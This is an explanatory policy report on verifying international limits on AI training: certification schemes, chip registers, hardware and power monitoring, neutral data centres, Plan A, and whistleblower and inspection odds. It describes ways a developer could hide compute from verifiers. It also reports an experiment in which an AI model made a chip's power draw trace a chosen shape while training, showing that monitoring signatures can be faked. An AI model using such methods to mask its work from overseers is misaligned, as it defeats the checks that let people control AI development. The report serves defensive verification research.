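To compare the proposals for AI, suppose Britain licenses a developer to train one model with up to 10²⁶ operations. The developer rents 12,000 chips in Malaysia for 300 days, and its research team works in Canada. The developer tells the British regulator that training took 8 × 10²⁵ operations. But at the speed assumed in the four-site example, the chips could perform about 1.24 × 10²⁶ operations in that time.

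The remaining 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations may have an innocent explanation, such as the chips standing idle or running other work. But the Canadian team may also have continued training the same model, which would take it past the limit. The British regulator has the declaration and the company's accounts, Malaysian officials can find out how many chips there are and how much electricity they used, and the researchers in Canada know what the chips were used for.

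### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions and would not normally deal with developers. States would agree on minimum standards, each national regulator would apply them to the companies in its territory, and the IAIO would check whether each country's oversight system was good enough.

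Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to it. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after a lead time, countries should have to put these restrictions into national law to be certified. Governments usually have to agree before they punish one of their number, and any of them may prefer to keep trading. If the restrictions are already in national law, they apply once a country loses its certificate, and governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing them.

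The proposal borrows from civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, where international bodies also assess how well states apply common rules. Experience in aviation is somewhat encouraging. In 2021 the United States decided that Mexico's aviation authority no longer met international safety standards and barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to American airports. Mexico reformed its law and regained its rating in 2023.

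The experience with money laundering is less reassuring about powerful countries. In 2016, evaluators for the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, found serious gaps in the United States' rules for identifying who owns companies, but the task force never put the country on its public list of problem countries. An IAIO might find it similarly difficult to withdraw a certificate from the United States or China, the two countries where a failure of oversight would matter most.

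In the three-country case, the IAIO might certify Britain, Malaysia and Canada without anyone noticing the extra training, because each regulator could run a sound system but hold only one part of the evidence. The certification standards would have to require the three to combine their records and say who is responsible for the developer as a whole, as the Basel standards do for banks.

If Malaysia had no certificate, the trade penalty would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell from a car or a medicine whether its designers used a model trained in Malaysia, so the ban would depend on companies' documents. Officials would have to decide whether a model trained in Malaysia by a British company's team in Canada counts as Malaysian. A developer that kept the model for its own research would have little to export. Refusing Malaysia chips in advance would be a stronger threat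 than an import ban.

The proposal also leaves out AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues expect military agreements to take longer and hope that civilian oversight could serve as a trial for them. Until such agreements exist, a government could remove a project from the IAIO's oversight by taking it over.

### Belfield's chip agreement

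In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) also proposes that an international body certify national systems, but would enforce this mainly by restricting access to chips. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Belfield argues that this would be easier to enforce than controls on nuclear technology. Each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

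His International AI Agency would also be closer to the IAEA than the IAIO is. It would monitor whether states comply with agreed safeguards, and later try out audits and inspections of data centres. At home, governments would start by requiring companies to announce large training runs and to report large data centres and any large foreign cloud computing jobs that run in data centres they own. Auditors could later receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips.

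In one method Belfield discusses, an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unannounced training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

In the three-country case, reports and challenges of this kind could rule out that the Malaysian chips stood idle. They would not show whether the chips were training the model or doing other work, so someone would still have to question the team in Canada. The penalty for a British licensee's breach could fall on Malaysia, which might lose future chip supplies, although the 12,000 chips already there would keep working. That gives Malaysia a good reason to watch foreign tenants closely, but perhaps also a reason not to report any breach it finds.

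Belfield acknowledges that the scheme makes much less sense if distributed training or better algorithms reduce the need for huge concentrations of chips. Rahman's simulations, published two years later, make that doubt more pressing. Belfield also expects that building such institutions could take years or decades.

### Direct inspection or cooperation between regulators

International inspectors with access to all three countries could settle the case most directly. They would count the chips in Malaysia, compare the job logs with the declaration in London and interview the researchers in Canada, without waiting for one government to answer another's requests. They would also be independent of all three governments, which matters if Britain wants to protect its own developer.

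States with leading AI companies are the least likely to agree to international inspection of those companies. Trager and colleagues leave contact with companies to national regulators, partly to ease the fear that inspectors would spread the companies' technology to rivals. A national regulator can also react faster to a breach. Their proposal would still let the IAIO monitor companies directly as a service to states that ask for it, which could suit a country with large data centres and few specialists. If wider inspection rights were voluntary, as the IAEA's Additional Protocol is, the states of most concern might not accept them.

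Regulators can also make agreements with each other. Securities regulators have had one since 2002, under which more than a hundred authorities promise to help each other obtain bank records, company ownership information and witness statements. An agreement between the British, Malaysian and Canadian AI regulators could go further and provide for joint inspections, led by Britain as the licensing country. Malaysian officials would use their own powers to enter the data centre, and Canadian officials would use theirs to question the team. British specialists would attend both.

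American accounting inspectors have shown that a regulator can inspect records abroad even when the two countries are rivals. For more than a decade, China did not let the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board fully inspect the Chinese auditors of companies listed in New York. Congress passed a law in 2020 that would ban trading in those companies' shares if the refusal continued. In August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement, and that autumn more than 30 American inspectors spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong reading audit files and taking testimony. The board then reported that it had gained complete access for the first time.

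China gave access to records about companies that wanted American investors, which is a much smaller concession than opening an AI laboratory. But the episode combined direct access with a trade penalty that one country could impose alone, and it took two years instead of decades. Britain could similarly refuse to license a developer that works in a country whose regulator will not cooperate.

Of the four arrangements, an agreement between the three regulators seems the most practical for the British case, because their interests are compatible and it requires no new organisation. The agreement needs firm deadlines and a duty to answer requests. In the Megaspeed investigation, Singapore asked the United States for records and says it received little, which shows that regulators cannot rely on goodwill alone. The agreement's weakness is regulatory arbitrage, since the developer can rent its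 next 12,000 chips in a country that has not signed it. Certification or chip controls would then be more useful, because they put pressure on countries that do not want to join.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not announced any agreement to check each other's development of it. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed on a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the agreement. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text calls it AI. The American term therefore doesn't mean that the countries agreed on limits for systems that surpass human intelligence.

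Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Exchanging testing methods could help them agree on the standards any certification system would need, but it doesn't oblige either country to show the other a model or a data centre.

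The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how the other could verify this, which would be very hard because an officer's approval leaves no trace visible to a foreign satellite. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but better sources do not confirm it.

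As of early December 2026, the known commitments cover talks, warnings and a principle about military decisions. They do not include declarations of data centres, shared chip records, inspections or a common limit on training. Each government decides what to report through the incident channel. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model, Beijing could warn Washington within minutes, but Washington would have no agreed way to check the account, or to learn of an incident that Beijing did not report.

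Anything more than this looks unlikely soon. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), but that was not an offer to admit inspectors.

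Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of states could start a certification system and admit others later. Britain, Canada and Malaysia could do so without waiting for the United States or China. They could share records about developers in their own territories, but could not directly supervise most of the leading developers. They would also need American help to cut off a country's chip supply.

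## Which checks could find AI work that no one has declared?

Regulators can share only the records they have, and those may not include an undeclared data centre or an unreported job in a declared one. To find such work, a verifier needs evidence that the developer doesn't control. Under most proposals, verifiers would look for it in the chips that did the work and among the people who knew about it.

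### Following the chips

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain why verifiers would rather track chips than anything else AI needs. Algorithms and data fit on a small drive, and electricity has countless other uses. AI chips are specialised, and a large project needs thousands of them. Compute accounting follows them in four steps:

1. The factory records each chip's serial number and first buyer.
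2. Every later owner reports selling, moving or scrapping the chip.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from the register and ask the owners to show them.
4. The verifier works out how much computing the chips could have done and compares it with the work their owners reported.

Recording new chips is fairly easy because so few companies make them, unless a government that wants to cheat controls the factory. But the register misses every chip sold before it opened, and Nvidia alone shipped almost 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, according to an estimate cited by Baker and colleagues. A government can order owners to register older chips, and verifiers could perhaps trace many of the others. Owners with something to hide would hold a disproportionate share of the chips still missing, because they have the most reason not to register. Judging by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, about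 a million chips could be unaccounted for.

Tracking chip transfers depends on owners reporting honestly. A company can report a chip as scrapped and keep it running, or sell it to a firm that soon disappears. Reporting every sale of a single chip would also be a burden, so Baker and colleagues suggest that small users could be exempt. That exemption carries a risk, since in Rahman's simulations a few dozen clusters small enough to be exempt could together exceed the EU's threshold.

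Spot checks of location work well for registered chips but can't find unregistered ones, because inspectors choose which chips to see from the register. If a company has secretly moved 100 of its 10,000 registered chips, an inspector who asks to see 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the missing ones. The company might relabel other chips or borrow some from another site for the day to hide the gap, so inspectors would need identity marks that are hard to copy, and perhaps cameras.

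The last step is the hardest, because a chip's top speed is a poor guide to how much work it did. According to Baker and colleagues, chips may use less than 1 per cent of their theoretical speed or as much as 90 per cent, depending on the task and the software. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 100 days. If the verifier assumes that training uses 40 per cent of that speed, the site could have performed about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and a declared run of that size would account for all the chips' time. But a developer who has secretly reached 50 per cent could have performed 4.3 × 10²⁵. The extra 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the site's real output, would not appear in the accounts. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent to be safe, an honest developer who manages only 40 per cent cannot account for a fifth of its chips' time.

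Electricity meters give a second estimate, but the energy a chip needs for each operation varies with the type of work, the cooling and the weather. A verifier could also compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern the declared work should produce, but developers may learn to fake such patterns. In a small, informal experiment in 2026, an AI model trained a real neural network while making the chip's power draw trace the rough outline of a reclining man.

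### Six layers of checks

Compute accounting is one of six layers of checks proposed by Baker and colleagues, each of which could in principle expose a violation on its own. Their RAND working paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and has not yet had formal peer review. They assume that a government breaking the rules may have chip designers, factories and cloud companies on its side, but they consider only violations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

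A violator can lie about declared work, declare forbidden work and hope nobody notices, run undeclared jobs on declared chips, or use chips that nobody knows about. A sensible violator will pick the option most likely to succeed, so even excellent checks on declared work do little good if nobody looks for hidden data centres.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
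| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of the programs, data and models it ran | Some chips have the features, but probably not secure enough ones | Hackers, and flaws that nobody can repair after sale |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Needs development, and the best version needs redesigned network equipment | Encrypted data |
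| Sensors outside the chip | Meters show how hard the chips worked, while trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Needs development, but could fit existing chips | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Ready | Small, loyal teams |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for contradictions | Ready | Staff who lie well |
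| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | In use | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Security features in the chip would give the clearest view, and Britain's AI Security Institute has already used some of them in a pilot with Anthropic. However, these features have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own technologies and comparable ones from its competitor AMD in 2024. If verifiers decided that existing chips were too insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

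Separate devices avoid part of this problem, since engineers can design them for security alone and add them to chips already in use. Precise measurements might require one device per chip, or millions in total. A verifier could instead use one per rack of servers, but a developer could then hide more work within the margin of error.

The three technical layers are less independent than they look when data centres are undeclared. A power meter can't measure a building that nobody has found, so the layers rely either on tracking chips from the factory or on chips and servers that stop working without regular permission. Neither method helps much with older chips that are already hidden. A permission system would also let whoever runs it switch off a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the verifier see each permission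 without being able to refuse it.

### Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre

A verifier who has found a data centre still has to learn what it does without exposing its owner's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, tries to solve this problem under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss, and that better algorithms quickly reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover.

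Suppose an American verifier wants to check a Chinese data centre. Under one proposed design, experts from both countries first inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously. While the chips run, the system produces a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment, for each piece of data and program code. The string doesn't reveal the data, but different data would not match it, so the verifier could detect any later substitution.

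China then encrypts the real data and sends them to a neutral data centre that the two countries built and guard together. The computers there confirm that the data match the commitments and run the agreed tests, such as checking whether a job trained a model beyond the permitted size. The American side learns only the results. It can also keep some of its test questions secret so that the developer cannot prepare a model to pass them.

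The commitments could come from the "confidential computing" features already in some advanced chips, which let two parties run a program on private data and see only the result. They could also come from new verification hardware installed in the data centre's network to record all traffic between machines. The two would fail in different ways, so countries could use both at once.

Harack and colleagues conclude that countries cannot verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues are less optimistic, and list unsolved problems in both the equipment and the analysis of its data. The two groups also disagree about evidence from staff. Harack's group thinks it is too unreliable to support an agreement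 by itself, whereas Baker's group counts three separate layers of it.

Much of the design is still theoretical. Harack and colleagues list as open research how well confidential computing would resist the most sophisticated attacks, what the network version would cost and how to build a neutral data centre secure enough for state secrets. Both sides would have to inspect every relevant machine, and the number depends on what counts as relevant. The most powerful consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and including them would add a very large number. If the system worked perfectly but covered only 80 per cent of a country's chips, governments would have to decide whether to accept the other 20 per cent going unchecked. Harack and colleagues rely mainly on satellites and intelligence to reveal sites outside the system.

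For military computing, Harack and colleagues suggest data centres in shipping containers, an idea they call highly speculative. Both sides would inspect a container at a shared facility, and its owner would then take it to a secret location. The container would keep sending proof of what its chips were doing and proof that nobody had opened it. This is one of the few ideas that would let a verifier check a secret military site without learning where it is. A rival might still find the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and timing when the container's sensors reacted. Repairs could also mean bringing the container back for another inspection.

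### The dispute over Plan A

A verifier may not need to check every computation. It could instead make sure that known data centres only run existing models and do not train new ones. Plan A, a 2026 policy proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests several ways to do this. It estimates that governments might reduce the unmonitored share of the world's AI computing to 0.1 per cent, at the optimistic end of its range. If they did, making training in monitored data centres about 1,000 times slower would be enough, because the unmonitored chips would be the greater danger.

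Supporters and critics of Plan A have argued about whether its methods would work. The plan would remove the fast network that connects racks of chips during training and leave the one that carries users' questions and the model's answers. By a rough estimate, the remaining network can carry a quarter as much data as the fast one, so removing the fast one would not slow training much by itself. Limiting each rack to 10 megabytes a second would be far stricter, because sending one uncompressed update of a trillion-parameter model would then take more than a day.

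Developers could respond with the low-communication training methods behind Covenant-72B. At that run's rate of compression, each rack would spend about 45 minutes sending updates for every five minutes of computing, so training would be roughly ten times slower rather than 1,000 times. This estimate extrapolates from a fairly small model trained with only 20 copies, and nobody has published a comparable run of a frontier model. Video-generation services also send far more data than chatbots, so a tight limit might stop legitimate work.

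The plan also includes wiping each rack's memory regularly so that secret training can't build up. In an early test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, a full wipe apparently took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. A contributor to Plan A replied that moving the storage drives out of the racks might cut the time to less than an hour.

A verifier could also repeat random samples of the work on a separate computer. If the verifier owns that computer, it can see which program ran, but it may also learn trade secrets and users' private questions. By one estimate, physical isolation could limit hidden leaks to about a kilobit a second. At that rate, stealing a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but a description of a new training method might fit on a few pages and leak within minutes. The contributor pointed out that data centres would run only approved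 programs and models, and that the standard version of Plan A would make much of this information open anyway, but agreed that it is an open question how far engineers can limit such leaks.

The developer's secrets are safer if it owns the second computer, but the verifier then can't read the program. In 2026, Daniel Reuter and colleagues proposed checking only how much data and computing each output requires. A chatbot's answer needs little of either, while training on a trillion words or word parts needs about a million times as much data as even a very long conversation. The approach looks promising, but outside experts have not yet established whether a developer could split training into pieces small enough to pass.

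Zero-knowledge proofs might allow inspection without giving up secrecy. They prove mathematically that a computer performed a calculation correctly and reveal nothing else about it. In one small test, producing the proof took over a million times as long as the calculation. If a verifier demanded proof for only one in a billion words of output, the proofs would use about 0.1 per cent of a data centre's capacity. That figure is still in dispute. The contributor to Plan A, citing specialists, thinks the proofs could need thousands of times more computation, because each may have to cover all the text that came before.

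All these methods apply to known data centres, so for undeclared work the 0.1 per cent estimate matters more than the argument about networks. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier chips, of which 0.1 per cent is about 20,000, but they estimate that about 50 times as many may stay unaccounted for. The unaccounted share would fall as tracked chips were added to the total. But even 20,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in under five months. If Plan A's target were met, a hidden project would be far behind the largest open ones but could still exceed a fixed limit in a licence.

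### What people can reveal

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI relies heavily on interviews and whistleblowers because it restricts research as well as training. Training runs of 10²² operations or more would need approval and monitoring, and runs of 10²⁴ or more would be banned. The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Developing a better algorithm may take only a few chips, so chip counts and power readings would probably miss it.

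Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and domestic police combine purchase records, mandatory reports, power data and tips to find AI chips. Their draft agreement would require clusters of more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to move to monitored facilities. Inspectors would need ongoing physical access to the chips there until engineers developed tamper-resistant controls inside them. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each would keep its own means of checking the other. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist and that verification could leak sensitive information.

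A large AI project has many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out builders, maintenance staff and suppliers' employees, who may know that a data centre exists without knowing what it computes. Similarly, an accountant may know about an unexplained electricity bill.

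A whistleblower programme has to protect employees even if their employer, or its government, monitors their phones and computers. Baker and colleagues would therefore send relevant employees on regular visits to an office that the verifier controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. If the company sent impostors in place of some employees, an impostor could report the deception. Paying informants may also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their tips lead to, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. Rewards also attract false accusations, so a verifier should pay only after confirming a tip independently.

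Interviews can reveal undeclared work even when the employee doesn't know of a violation and has no wish to expose anyone. In the interview, the employee could check the parts of the company's declaration that concern their own work. An engineer who remembers that a cluster was busy throughout March would notice if the company had declared it idle. Compartmentalisation offers less protection against this kind of check, because the engineer doesn't have to know what the cluster was doing. Compartmentalisation still helps a company that lets only a few loyal people near the hidden work. Better lie detectors might show that these people are lying, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing the technology because governments could abuse it.

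Automation could reduce the number of witnesses further. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, a project may need only a few managers and technicians. Baker and colleagues suggest that the law could require developers to train these systems to refuse forbidden work and report it. A developer could remove this training, but whoever removed it would be another potential witness.

Intelligence agencies don't need the suspect's cooperation, which makes them especially useful against a hostile state. But their evidence is hard to share, and countries without strong agencies would have to trust those that have them. In an agreement between the United States and China, a third country might reasonably expect each to watch the other closely.

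A challenge inspection could turn such a suspicion into evidence that others can examine, though no state requested one in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. Scher and colleagues include these inspections among their methods for finding chips. Baker and colleagues treat inspections for hidden clusters only as a supplement, because someone first has to suggest where to look.

### An illustrative calculation

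The chance that an insider reports a hidden project depends heavily on how many people understand it. Suppose 200 people understand the project well enough to report it, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. If the company divides the work so that only 20 people understand the project, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 per cent.

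Suppose also that the project uses four hidden sites, and that they are among 200 places where an AI cluster could plausibly be. A regulator inspects 40 of the 200 at random. The chance that it misses all four is

(160 × 159 × 158 × 157) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.41

so it finds at least one 59 per cent of the time. If inspections and reports are independent, the project with 20 insiders escapes both with a probability of 0.41 × 0.82, or about 0.33. The combined chance of detection is therefore about 67 per cent. With 200 insiders, it would be about 95 per cent.

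These figures are invented, and it is probably too generous to assume that the 200 insiders decide independently, because they work for the same managers and hear the same justification for the secrecy. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the company has chosen or frightened its staff so well that nobody will talk, and that otherwise each person has a 2 per cent chance of reporting. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the 200 reports falls from 87 to 49 per cent. The Soviet biological weapons programme had few defectors in nearly two decades.

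The inspection figure is just as sensitive to its assumptions. If only two of the four sites are on the regulator's list, the chance of finding one drops from 59 to 36 per cent. If all four are listed but inspectors recognise a hidden cluster only half the time they visit one, the chance drops to 34 per cent. The two checks may also fail together, since a company careful enough to limit its secret to 20 people has probably hidden its buildings well too.

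Tips and inspections can also make each other more effective. Inspectors may learn from a single tip which building to visit, instead of choosing at random. A company that fears inspections may need more people to move or disguise its hardware, and each of them could report the company.

The chance of a report from the 20 insiders rises to 63 per cent over five years. But a training run might last only 100 days, and the chance of a report in that time is about 5 per cent. The model may already exist in several copies by the time a regulator hears of the project.

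A report or an odd reading rarely proves a violation by itself. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site more closely and demand more intrusive tests if doubts remain. In an extreme case, it could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. This would stop violations on known chips but would be expensive if the suspicion proved wrong.

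### What is ready to use

A regulator enforcing a licence at home has an easier task than a verifier facing a hostile state. If the regulator trusts a chip's manufacturer, it doesn't have to check the chip for secret changes. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier that trusts the performance counters built into chips doesn't need separate sensors to estimate the chips' work. A cloud provider with no stake in the developer's project can supply logs that the developer didn't write. These shortcuts are weaker when the developer owns its data centres, and they fail if the government runs the hidden project.

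The table assumes that the legislature has given the regulator the necessary powers at home.

| Check | At home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Usable now for new chips; older ones depend on owners and investigators | Export reports are usable now, but counting chips on site needs the host's consent |
| Comparing capacity with reported work | Usable now as a rough check, with logs and electricity meters | Needs consent, and new devices if neither side trusts the other's logs |
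| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Anyone may send a tip, but regular private interviews need consent |
| Intelligence | Usable now within the limits of domestic law | Usable now without consent |
| Random or challenge inspections | Usable now | Needs consent or a treaty |
| Tests in a neutral data centre | Needs new hardware, and seldom necessary if the regulator may inspect directly | Needs new hardware and consent |

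Most of the checks that work now rely on records and people, so a regulator could start with a chip register, protected channels for whistleblowers and random inspections while engineers develop the rest. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the remaining technical problems were receiving little or no research. They recommend running pilot projects, then having leading security experts attack the devices before anyone mass-produces them.
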